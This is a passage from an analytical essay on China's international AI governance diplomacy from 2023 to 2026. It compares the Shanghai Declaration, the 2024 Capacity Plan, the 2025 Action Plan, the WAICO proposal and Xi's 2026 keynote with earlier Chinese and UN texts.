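WAIC opened in Shanghai three days later and issued a declaration that returned to the language of 2023. TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) reports that Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary, released it. The full text, in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five parts covering development, safety, governance, public participation and social wellbeing.

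The declaration brings back the language of "equal rights", equal opportunities and equal rules. It again demands that suppliers obey the laws of the countries that receive their products, and adds that they must respect those countries' "religious and cultural traditions and values". It names the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance, a stronger formula than the Assembly had accepted that week. Unlike the Initiative, it also promises to monitor AI's effect on employment, calls for fair distribution of AI infrastructure, and includes a short section on consulting the public through surveys and other means.

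The declaration is worded as an agreement ("We agree", "We resolve", "We decide to jointly combat"), but it lists no signatories. It closes by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments had not already signed it and supports treating it as a statement by the hosts.

### Ten workshops and a group of friends

Wang (2024) announced the Capacity Plan on 25 September 2024, at a high-level meeting on AI capacity building that China and Zambia held at UN headquarters during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, he told the meeting that a first workshop had already taken place in Shanghai, with the UN Secretariat as co-host and participants from nearly 40 countries.

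Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces it in full. It has five goals and ten actions. The goals are better infrastructure, AI in industry, training, diverse and secure data, and safety. The actions are mostly offers of cooperation in the same areas:

- building infrastructure and joint laboratories
- developing models for fields such as health care, farming and education
- using AI for climate and conservation work
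- setting up a cooperation platform and open-source communities
- running short and medium-term training programmes
- holding workshops
- teaching the public about AI
- creating language and data resources
- improving data infrastructure
- sharing methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI

Eight of the ten actions begin "China is ready to", so a developing country can tell whom to approach but not what it will get. The plan's only target with both a number and a date was the government's promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China attached no budget to this promise and did not say how many people it would train, but it was still more than the 2023 Initiative had offered. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later described another workshop as "a concrete step" in carrying out both the plan and the UN resolution. Xi's 2026 training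 pledge is larger.

The plan also offered "AI Plus" to other countries eleven months before the State Council issued its main domestic policy under that name.

Wang ended his speech by proposing a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. A UN group of friends is an informal set of countries that meet to promote a subject, and it has no powers. China and Zambia chaired this group's first meeting on 3 December 2024. More than 80 other countries sent representatives, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attendance therefore doesn't show support for Chinese policy. The China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025) reports that a side event in May 2025 drew over 70 countries and international organisations.

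The Group of Friends did not exist in July, when the Assembly adopted the resolution, although Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, credits the Group with tabling it. Wang proposed the Group nearly three months after the adoption, and it first met more than two months after that. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes the December meeting as a follow-up to the resolution, and Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* dates the Group's formal establishment to that day. The mistake is easy to make, since Zambia was both an original sponsor of the resolution and the Group's co-chair, but it makes a resolution with 143 sponsors look like the work of a standing bloc.

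### Sovereignty, equal rights and access

The main criticism of this agenda is that its attractive language protects governments from scrutiny. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international rules that match its own. Lingua Sinica similarly argues that Chinese texts on AI use "fairness" and "multilateralism" to promote rules centred on states, as an alternative to norms centred on individual rights.

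The sovereignty paragraph of the 2023 Initiative makes local law the standard for any AI product from abroad. In China, rules issued in 2023 forbid generative AI to produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. A foreign company that censored its chatbot to comply would be following the Initiative. The Initiative also condemns "disinformation" and interference in "social order" without defining either, so a government could apply the terms to accurate reports it found inconvenient. The "equal rights" belong to countries, so they do not help a citizen whose government blocks a chatbot.

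China's diplomats answer that the real injustice is lack of access. Fu told the Assembly that people in most countries, especially developing ones, had not yet been able to "truly access, use and benefit from AI". Supporters add that developing countries backed the agenda for that reason. The resolution was adopted without a vote, but the list of early sponsors fits this claim, as does the text's focus on connectivity, skills and money. South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, described the resolution as promoting cooperation on capacity building and making AI ethical and equitable.

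Developing countries also have reasons to care about sovereignty. A government that depends on foreign companies for its AI may want a say over them without wanting to censor anyone. When the Assembly set up its AI panel and dialogue in August 2025, a speaker for a group of developing countries stressed "sovereignty, equity and transparency" and called capacity building a core priority, according to the United Nations.

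Both sides tend to treat the Chinese texts as one package, and they aren't.

| | 2023 Initiative | UN resolution | Shanghai Declaration | 2024 Capacity Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | Equal opportunities | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | Equitable benefits for the Global South (developing countries as a group) |
| Sovereignty | Respect for sovereignty and local law | No mention | Independent development and respect for local law | "Sovereign equality" as a principle |
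| Human rights | No mention | Full respect for human rights | No mention | No mention, apart from digital rights of women and children |
| Trade and technology barriers | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | Non-discriminatory business environment | "Avoid technical barriers" | Cooperation on supply chains |
| New institution | UN talks on a body to govern AI | None | A global governance mechanism | A platform for capacity building |

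The UN resolution doesn't mention sovereignty by name, although Basu describes it as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The closest it comes is reaffirming the UN Charter, which rests on the equality of sovereign states. It also calls for full respect for human rights, which none of the three texts that China issued itself does. The criticism is therefore much stronger against the Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration than against the resolution. These differences also mean that the resolution's 143 sponsors aren't evidence that the world accepts the Initiative's view of sovereignty. Xinhua made roughly that argument when it wrote that the resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative.

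The local-law rule could also be awkward for China. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use it. If a country's law protected that material, the supplier would arguably be breaking the Initiative's rule. The Initiative has no procedure for complaints, so this is theoretical for now, but a government could cite Xi's text when negotiating with a Chinese supplier.

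Basu doubted in May 2026 that China had won over the developing world, writing that developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend the seminars but have not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomacy or its proposed institutions, and that many of them also value human rights safeguards. The claim about institutions was soon out of date, because 29 countries signed the WAICO treaty two months later. The claim about values still looks right. The best evidence for it is the resolution, which includes human rights, leaves out sovereignty, and won China wider support than any of the other texts.

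## The 2025 action plan and the proposal for a cooperation organization

China had to agree on the wording of the 2024 UN resolution with other governments to get it passed. On 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC, China put forward two initiatives on its own authority, the 13-point 2025 Action Plan and a proposal for WAICO.

### Li Qiang's speech and the American plan

Li said that global AI governance was "still fragmented" and that countries differed widely over how to regulate the technology. He wanted them to agree on a common framework "as soon as possible", Reuters (2025) reported. He also warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent. He did not name the United States, though its export controls are one reason Chinese companies are short of chips.

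WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), a summary by the UN's intellectual property agency, lists his three suggestions: wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. His offers mostly concerned access and innovation. According to UNB (2025), a Bangladeshi news agency, China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, to do joint research, and to be more open with its open-source technology. *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that he named three risks: deepfakes, the proliferation of AI, and hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. He added that AI must remain a tool that humans control.

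Three days earlier, on 23 July, the White House had adopted its own plan, the *AI Action Plan*. On the plan's website, the White House describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The measures include tighter export controls on computing hardware, programmes to sell American AI to allies, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies (Digital Policy Alert, 2025).

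Commentators compared the two plans. Cairns wrote for CNN that China's came "just days after" the American one, and Tao contrasted Chinese multilateralism with an American "race to win". The timing helped China but was probably luck, since officials do not draft and clear a 13-point diplomatic text in three days.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Washington, because the American plan is mainly a national strategy. Its Chinese counterparts are the 2017 Plan, with its references to "commanding heights", and the AI Plus policy that the State Council issued a month after Li's speech, both of which concern China's own economy and technology. The two governments did differ over international bodies, since Washington wanted to reduce China's influence in the existing ones and Beijing wanted to found another. President Trump also issued executive orders on AI exports and data-centre permits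 on the day his plan came out, which gave American agencies instructions to carry out, whereas China's 13 points assigned no tasks to any ministry.

### The 13 points by subject

China's foreign ministry wrote that the conference "published" the plan, and Cao wrote that the conference "adopted" it. The text has no signatories, so it is safest to treat it as China's own, like the previous year's Shanghai Declaration. The table groups the points in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) and lists them beside the 2023 principles.

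| Subject | Points | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and infrastructure | 1–4, 7, 9 | AI should increase wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change | Clean power, networks and data centres; common standards for computing power; energy and water efficiency standards; early use of AI in public services |
| Open source and data | 5, 6 | Release technology on open-source terms; protect personal data | Cross-border open-source communities; shared datasets; possibly a global platform for sharing data |
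| Standards | 8 | International rules, developed gradually with wide participation | More dialogue among national standards bodies; support for three international ones |
| Safety | 10 | Test systems by level of risk; keep AI under human control | A testing system; shared information on threats; emergency response; ways to trace AI services |
| United Nations | 11 | UN talks on an institution to govern AI | Support for the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue |
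| Capacity building | 12 | Aid and a greater voice for developing countries | Joint laboratories, training, datasets and mutual recognition of safety assessments |

The remaining point, the thirteenth, encourages companies, think tanks and researchers from different countries to keep talking to one another.

The 2025 action plan does more to turn principle into specific tasks on open source than on any other subject. In 2023 China had simply called for releasing technology on open-source terms. The 2025 plan asks governments and companies to build shared platforms, write safety guidelines for open-source communities, work out compliance rules, publish technical documentation and make products from different suppliers compatible. However, it calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". It does not say who decides what is sensitive, and Washington could use the same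 exception to defend its chip controls.

Capacity building also became more specific. Point 12 is addressed to "leading countries in AI", a group that includes China. Its most interesting item is a platform for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, through which one country would accept another's tests. This could save a government with no testing laboratory a good deal of money, and it would benefit Chinese suppliers if that government accepted Chinese tests.

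China moved from supporting talks about an unspecified UN institution to supporting two named UN bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Supporting these bodies is the easiest task in the plan to check. The General Assembly set the terms for both a month later, although many governments worked on them.

The safety point adds useful detail on emergency response and on data security during training, but some of its wording is weak. In 2023 China called on countries to set different rules for different levels of risk, but in 2025 it said they needed to "explore" doing so. The plan sets no limits on what AI systems may do. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised that subject at the same opening ceremony, saying that China and the United States should discuss whether AI can control weapons, replicate itself or learn automatically.

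The plan backs standards work at the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, where China already takes part. In 2017, the State Council wanted Chinese companies to lead such work so that their products would sell abroad. That was probably still a motive in 2025. Common standards for computing power, for instance, could help Chinese chipmakers, whose customers often have software written for Nvidia's chips.

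The plan omits several of the sharper passages of 2023. It does not condemn exclusive groups, technological monopolies or coercive measures, and it leaves out military AI, disinformation and interference in other countries' affairs. It keeps respect for sovereignty but drops the demand that suppliers obey local law. China had not abandoned these complaints, since Li made some of them on stage that day, but leaving them out of the plan made it easier for foreign guests to welcome it.

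The plan also has no budget or deadlines, and most of its sentences describe what "we" need, support or encourage. Tao credits China with turning its principles into "concrete steps". That is fair for open source and capacity building, but the plan doesn't make any particular body responsible for those steps. The 2024 Capacity Plan was narrower but firmer. In it, China promised ten workshops by the end of 2025.

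### What China said WAICO would do

The Action Plan does not mention WAICO, although China announced both on the same day. Details of the proposal came from officials. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) cites unnamed "sources involved in the matter", and Cao attributes several of the same sentences to Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs. They gave the organisation three purposes:

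- to be a platform where countries cooperate on innovation and on practical uses of AI
- to help countries in the Global South build capacity and an AI industry of their own, so that they benefit equally
- to coordinate countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and gradually form a global framework and international standards

The last purpose is by far the most ambitious, because an organisation that writes international standards needs governments and companies to follow them, while one that runs training courses needs only teachers and money. Chinese officials softened it by saying that the framework would have "broad consensus" and would respect differences in national policy, a condition that China had also attached to international rules in 2023.

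China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the organization's headquarters. Officials said they wanted to make use of China's strength in AI, and Shanghai's in particular. China would discuss arrangements with any country willing to join.

The proposal left out most of what a government would need to know before joining, including whether the organisation could make binding decisions, how members would vote, who would run it, what members would have to pay, and whether China would cover the costs. Basu called the proposal "light on logistical and administrative details". Some vagueness is normal before terms are negotiated, and it helps the proposer by giving other governments less to object to.

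The new body's relationship to the UN was a harder problem. In 2023 China had supported talks on an AI institution within the UN, and the Action Plan called the UN the "main channel". WAICO would be separate from the UN but do some of the same work. In July 2025 China had also joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in a declaration on AI governance. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao, 2026), describes that declaration as "explicitly rejecting fragmentation and duplication". Li had also complained of fragmentation, yet he proposed to address it by creating another organisation. China said, then and later, that WAICO would focus mainly on cooperation and would support the UN's work. That is plausible for training and joint research, but less so for a global framework of rules.

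China had recent experience of founding such a body. Two months before Li's speech, 33 countries signed a convention in Hong Kong to create the International Organization for Mediation, which settles disputes between states and others by negotiation. China and a few partners began work on it in 2022, and the organization opened in October 2025.

The conference also produced the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which did not need a treaty. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) announced that the center would work on capacity building and help develop "widely accepted" international frameworks. The center is at Fudan University, with Yao as its secretary general, and it became one of the main promoters of WAICO.

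### Advocacy from Tianjin to Beijing

Chinese leaders spent the next eleven months presenting this agenda to different audiences, though they did not always mention WAICO.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security and economic group in which China and Russia are the largest powers, met in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. Its leaders issued a statement on AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They welcomed China's 2024 Capacity Plan and the Group of Friends at the UN, and agreed to seek investment for AI projects through the SCO's network of banks. They also promised to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", which is what China wanted WAICO to do, but they did not mention WAICO, which Li had proposed five weeks earlier. The statement lists nine of the SCO's ten member states,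 omitting India.

In a longer declaration from the same summit, the SCO's leaders emphasised that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, "in line with" the UN's 2024 capacity-building resolution. The wording about an equal right comes from Xi's 2023 Initiative, not the resolution, so the leaders had in effect mistakenly credited it to the UN.

On 23 September, Li launched the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative at a meeting on China's development programme at UN headquarters in New York. The text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), invites every country to run five "campaigns" that use AI for public wellbeing, science, industry, culture and the training of skilled people. Its name and approach come from a domestic policy issued the previous month, China's State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation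 of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which was addressed to provincial governments and ministries. The international version has no stages or targets and is addressed to governments that China cannot instruct. It also contains almost nothing on safety, apart from a phrase about development and security reinforcing each other.

The speech contained more than the initiative did. In *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting* (Li, 2025), the premier recalled the WAICO proposal and promised a funding programme for digital capacity building in developing countries over the next five years. This was the nearest China came to a financial commitment on AI that year, but the money was for digital skills and services generally, and Li didn't say how much it would be. He gave figures for other pledges in the speech, such as 2,000 small aid projects and 200 maritime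 projects for island states.

Xi first promoted WAICO himself on 1 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. In his speech, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he hoped it would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on strategies, rules and standards. He gave it one sentence in a speech that also covered green energy, trade and ageing populations. That sentence did not mention the Global South, which made sense because APEC's members include the United States, Japan and Australia. A wire report carried by LexisNexis reported him as saying that the organisation "could set governance rules", but the official English text mentions only cooperation on rules.

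The same report noted that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Trump missed the leaders' summit because he had flown home after meeting Xi in South Korea. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the speech drew a "positive response from the international community" but names no country that responded.

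On 17 June 2026, shortly before WAIC, China's State Council Information Office released a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. Its main subject is the Global Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international relations that Xi announced in September 2025. It covers AI in two paragraphs, between climate change and public health. They list almost everything China had done on AI since 2023, including the 2025 Action Plan, which Xi left out of his own list a month later. They also return to the topic of military AI, calling for weapon systems to remain under human control "at all times".

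Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as balancing global ambition with financial restraint. The restraint is clear on AI, where the government mentions workshops, a "Digital South" project and WAICO but gives no figure for any of them. It does give figures for other causes: 4 billion dollars for its main development fund, 1.5 billion yuan for biodiversity and 10 million dollars for UN Women.

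Wang Yi promoted WAICO when he presented the white paper, but officials still gave the public no further detail. CGTN, the state broadcaster, described the organisation that day in nearly the same words Xinhua had used eleven months earlier, with Shanghai still the "tentatively planned" headquarters. Diplomats had presumably been negotiating a treaty in the meantime, because representatives signed one four weeks later.

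### Basu's pivot from infrastructure to norms

Arindrajit Basu, who studies cyberspace and sovereignty at Leiden University, argued in May 2026 that all this amounted to a pivot. In his account, China disliked the American-led system for governing the internet from the 1990s onwards but had little power to change it. Few countries at first copied its Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. China instead gained influence through companies that sold 5G networks and facial recognition systems on several continents, often more cheaply than Western rivals. These sales gave Beijing some control over how countries used the technology and which technical standards they adopted.

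Basu thinks Beijing is now also trying to rewrite the rules, and has a better chance than before for two reasons. First, governments, including democracies such as India and Indonesia, now censor and shut down the internet more often, so state control is easier to defend abroad. Second, the United States has withdrawn from much of this diplomacy. The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber staff and, early in 2026, left two international groups that promote digital rights and cybersecurity training. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN.

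The 2023 Initiative offers norms but no infrastructure, so Beijing was already trying to shape the rules for AI 21 months before Li proposed WAICO. It had started trying to shape the rules for the internet much earlier. In the white paper, the government dates its World Internet Conference to 2014 and puts respect for "cyber sovereignty" first among its principles.

China's AI documents became more concrete after 2023. They set out principles first, then workshops in 2024, and then data centres, open-source communities and AI in hospitals and factories in 2025. Yao describes the year after the Action Plan as a move from a "principled initiative" to institutions, capacity building and projects. Yao's centre exists to promote this programme, so its account of the results should be treated with some caution, but the order of the documents supports Yao's description.

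Basu could reasonably reply that he was comparing 2025 with decades of equipment sales, and that he describes the new diplomacy as complementing exports. On that reading, most of his argument holds, but "pivot" is the wrong word because China kept selling. Tao's list of 2025 projects includes Chinese-backed language models in Laos and Malaysia, along with exports of Huawei's chips and cloud services. The real change that year was that China proposed an international body that it would host, after supporting talks about one in 2023.

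His prediction about the UN also looks plausible. The SCO, in which China is influential, provided a small example of how it could work when its members agreed on a declaration that gave a UN text a stronger reading than the UN had adopted. If WAICO's members did the same and then voted together at the UN, the effect would be larger.

Basu was more doubtful about China's chances of winning support, because developing countries had not explicitly endorsed its AI diplomacy or its proposed institutions. He expected them to keep dealing with China, Europe and the United States at once, as most had done when China and Russia promoted state control of the internet.

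His point about diplomacy was too strong even when he wrote it. The SCO's statement, backed mostly by developing countries, had explicitly welcomed the Capacity Plan and the Group of Friends. As far as the public record shows, he was right about the institutions at the time. In the June white paper, the government claimed support from nearly 160 countries and international organisations for the Global Governance Initiative but gave no number for WAICO.

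## Xi's 2026 keynote compared with the earlier texts

Xi gave his keynote a month after the white paper came out. The keynote is under 1,500 words in English, and most of it repeats points Chinese officials had made before. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026) presents the official Chinese and English versions side by side, and they differ in several places. The English sometimes makes an old phrase look new or a firm one look weak.

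The closest source for much of the speech is a domestic text, the state media summary of a Politburo study session on AI held on 25 April 2025. Several sentences of the keynote repeat the summary, in one case character for character. At a study session, an outside expert lectures the Party's leaders and Xi then speaks. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the 2025 lecture. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) reproduces the summary with an English translation. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in October 2018, according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

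### The four opening questions

Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where a group of young scholars first proposed the idea of AI. This was the only time he named the United States, and it was a compliment. He then put four questions to the world. The official English shortens them, and the newsletter Sinocism's more literal version, Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, is closer to the Chinese. In paraphrase, they are:

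- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be guaranteed?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

The consultancy Trivium China (2026) wrote that Xi "leaned unusually hard into the risks". That is fair for the questions in his keynote, since nothing like them appears in the earlier texts. But he introduced them by speaking of great opportunities and "challenges to governance", which is milder than his statement at the Politburo session that AI had brought "unprecedented risks and challenges".

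In the rest of the speech, Xi responds to the second and third questions with proposals for laws and early warning, and to the fourth with offers to developing countries. He takes no position on the first, which is the most novel of the four, beyond remarking that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity".

### Four observations in a familiar order

Xi then made four "observations", on openness, security, civilizations and global governance. Their order matches his four global initiatives for foreign policy, on development, security, civilization and governance. Chinese scholars had already applied the first three initiatives to AI. Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University, argued in a 2024 article that these three should guide AI governance towards common development, universal security and mutual learning among civilizations. State television sorted Xi's observations under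 the same four headings, according to *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), an account of the programme by Fudan's CGAIG.

The table leaves out the safety passage in the second observation.

| Passage in the keynote | Closest earlier wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, open source and industry | April 2025 study session; 2023 Initiative on open source | Repeated |
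| "Overstretching" national security | Foreign ministry reply to US Vice President JD Vance, February 2025 | Repeated, but new to China's main AI governance texts |
| Diversity of civilizations | 2024 Capacity Plan; 2023 Initiative on common values | Sharpened |
| Strategies, rules, standards and a global framework | April 2025 study session | Repeated almost word for word |
| "Historical injustice" | Xi's speech to African leaders, September 2024 | New to AI |

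### Openness without self-reliance

In his first observation, Xi called for open source, sharing and the use of AI in every industry. The point about industry comes largely from the study session, where he had listed innovation, industrial development and applications in the same order and also spoken of upgrading traditional industries and developing emerging and future ones.

In the keynote, Xi left out the reasons he had given the Politburo in April 2025, when he wanted China to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI. He had admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software to give China an "autonomous, controllable" system. The headline of the summary of his Politburo remarks was about self-reliance, a word missing from the keynote. The keynote and the Politburo remarks are compatible, because a country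 can give away its models while trying to make its own chips. But a foreign government that read only the Shanghai speech would miss the self-reliance part of the policy.

Xi's 2026 keynote uses the same Chinese verb for open-source AI as the 2023 text, *guli* ("encourage"). The official English translation in 2023 rendered it as "call for", so the change to "encourage" in the 2026 English suggests a retreat that the Chinese doesn't support. UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) confirms the 2023 Chinese wording.

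Xi repeated the commitment to open source amid speculation that Chinese companies will soon stop releasing their best models, because training costs are rising and powerful models are riskier to give away. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, who notes this speculation in DigiChina's forum, takes the speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to abandon open source yet. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), as published by Jiemian, leaves more room for closed models than the speech does. In it, China supported open source "in a responsible manner" and said that countries should respect "the independent choices of enterprises", a line that a company could cite to justify keeping its model closed.

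### "Overstretching" national security

The second observation is mostly about safety, but it ends with Xi asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

The clear precedent for this part of the keynote is the 2023 Initiative's passage against ideological lines, exclusive groups and coercive measures. The Chinese version of that passage is harsher than the official English. It twice accuses unnamed countries of acting "maliciously" (*eyi*), and the English omits the word both times. The keynote's term "overstretching" (*fanhua*, literally "to generalise"), however, does not appear in the 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, the 2024 Capacity Plan or the 2025 Action Plan.

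Chinese diplomats had already used Xi's phrase about national security elsewhere. In February 2025 Vance told an AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens and subsidising cheap technology for export, as summarised in Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025). The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China opposed "generalising the concept of national security", in AFP's translation (2025). In the same sentence he repeated China's 2023 objection to drawing lines based on ideology, combining it with the complaint Xi would later make in Shanghai.

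China also uses the phrase on subjects other than AI and with audiences other than Washington. In July 2026 Wang Yi told visiting members of the European Parliament that China and Europe should avoid "overstretching the concept of security" in their exchanges, according to Trivium China. The Associated Press called it a longstanding Chinese complaint (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

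In his 2026 keynote, Xi made a spokesman's phrase part of his own programme for AI governance. The resulting passage is narrower than the 2023 one, in which China attacked the restrictions themselves. Xi attacked the justification for them, accused nobody of malice and did not mention exclusive groups.

That last omission is odd, because by then the phrase "exclusive groups" had a much better target. In late 2025 the United States had launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and Xi may not have wanted to spoil it. He may also have held back because foreign leaders who also deal with Washington were present.

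The complaint is weak because Xi gave no test for when a security concern becomes overstretched, and every government thinks its own concerns are reasonable. That includes China, whose State Council tied AI to national security in the 2017 Plan. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models. If it does so on security grounds, other governments could make the same complaint about China.

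### The "solo performance"

Just before announcing that WAICO had been established, Xi said AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country". The Chinese for "a single country", *mouge guojia*, can also mean "a certain country", which makes it a little clearer that he was hinting at a particular one.

The closest earlier wording is Li Qiang's warning at WAIC 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi's version refers to only one country and omits companies. It is sharper because its criticism cannot apply to China, which could have been one of the few countries Li described.

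Reporters understood him to mean the United States. In Ng and Chan's headline, Xi chides the country for its curbs on sharing technology, and in their report they explain both remarks by pointing to American-led restrictions. They also quote George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, who attended the conference: "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology." Zheng (2026) wrote in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, for the German broadcaster DW, that Xi did not openly refer to the United States but that the challenge to American dominance was "unmistakable".

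This reading is almost certainly right, though it remains an inference. No other country restricts the sale of AI chips to China on a comparable scale, and Chinese officials name Washington when they make the same complaint on other occasions. The ambiguity was useful to Xi because his guests could applaud a general principle without endorsing an attack on the United States.

The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), includes the sentence about national security but not the one about a solo performance. The ministry cut much of the speech, including both musical metaphors, so the choice may mean only that it valued the policy complaint more than the imagery.

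### Civilizations and the values of AI

The third observation seems the most likely to contain new language. Xi said AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of different countries' cultures. He also wanted to use AI to increase understanding among civilizations, which he compared to a garden.

Some of the keynote's apparent novelty comes from translation. China had already promised to protect the diversity of civilizations (*wenming*) in the 2024 Capacity Plan, but the official English translation uses "cultural diversity", so anyone comparing the English versions would miss the link. The 2025 Action Plan also mentions the diversity of human civilization.

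In both plans, however, diversity mainly meant more varied training data and language resources, which China wanted in order to make AI systems less biased. In 2026 Xi gave the subject a quarter of his advice to the world and warned about what AI itself might do to cultures. State television called this China's consistent position. China had indeed supported the principle before, but had given it less prominence.

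Xi's wording on values also changed. In 2023 China asked countries to develop AI in line with "humanity's common values", which it listed as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. In 2026 Xi said that people must use these common values to "shape the values of AI". He did not repeat the list, but Chinese officials use the phrase for the same six values. The new wording treats AI systems as having values (*jiazhiguan*) of their own, which makes sense now that hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots for advice.

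The worry behind the passage is reasonable. If a few companies in two countries build the models that everyone uses, those models will tend to reflect their makers' languages and assumptions. But this applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones, and Xi did not say what a Chinese developer should do about it. He also did not resolve the conflict between following values common to all humanity and respecting what is unique to each country. A model cannot always do both, since governments disagree about what democracy and freedom require.

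In the forum, Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, uses Taiwan to test the promise. Taiwan is developing a language model trained on its government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and text in traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project, despite its repeated calls to respect other cultures. Xi's wording lets Beijing exclude Taiwan, because it protects the cultures of "countries" and Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is one. This focus on countries also means the wording offers little to a minority whose own government neglects its language.

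Costigan also thinks that officials in Washington will dismiss such lines, but that this hardly matters because Xi was speaking to countries without leading AI companies of their own. That seems right, since those countries have practical reasons to fear relying on someone else's models.

### The sentence from the Politburo

The fourth observation, on global governance, contains the speech's closest match to an earlier text. Xi called for countries to align their AI "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards" and to form a consensus-based global governance framework "at an early date". In Chinese, 34 consecutive characters match the April 2025 summary, ignoring punctuation.

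The Chinese texts all use the same wording, a framework that has broad consensus (*guangfan gongshi*), but the English translations differ. The CSIS version has "a globally recognized governance framework", CSET's translator left out the word "consensus", and the English version of the keynote has "consensus-based".

The Politburo sentence combined elements of earlier Chinese statements. The 2023 Initiative had called for governance frameworks based on broad consensus, and Li had listed strategies, rules and standards at WAIC in July 2024. Xi added the urgency in 2025. Fifteen months later he still wanted the framework "at an early date", again without specifying a date.

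He made a few small changes for Shanghai:

- The Politburo text ends with a framework "and standards", and the keynote drops those last words. This probably means little, because technical standards appear earlier in the sentence and the chair's statement calls for faster work on them.
- In April 2025 Xi wanted to help the Global South with "technological" capacity. In 2026 he dropped the adjective, which brings the phrase closer to the UN resolution's broader idea of capacity building.
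- The Politburo text put help for the Global South first and global rules second. Xi reversed the order.
- He added "true multilateralism", which comes from the 2024 Capacity Plan, and a clause about the UN.

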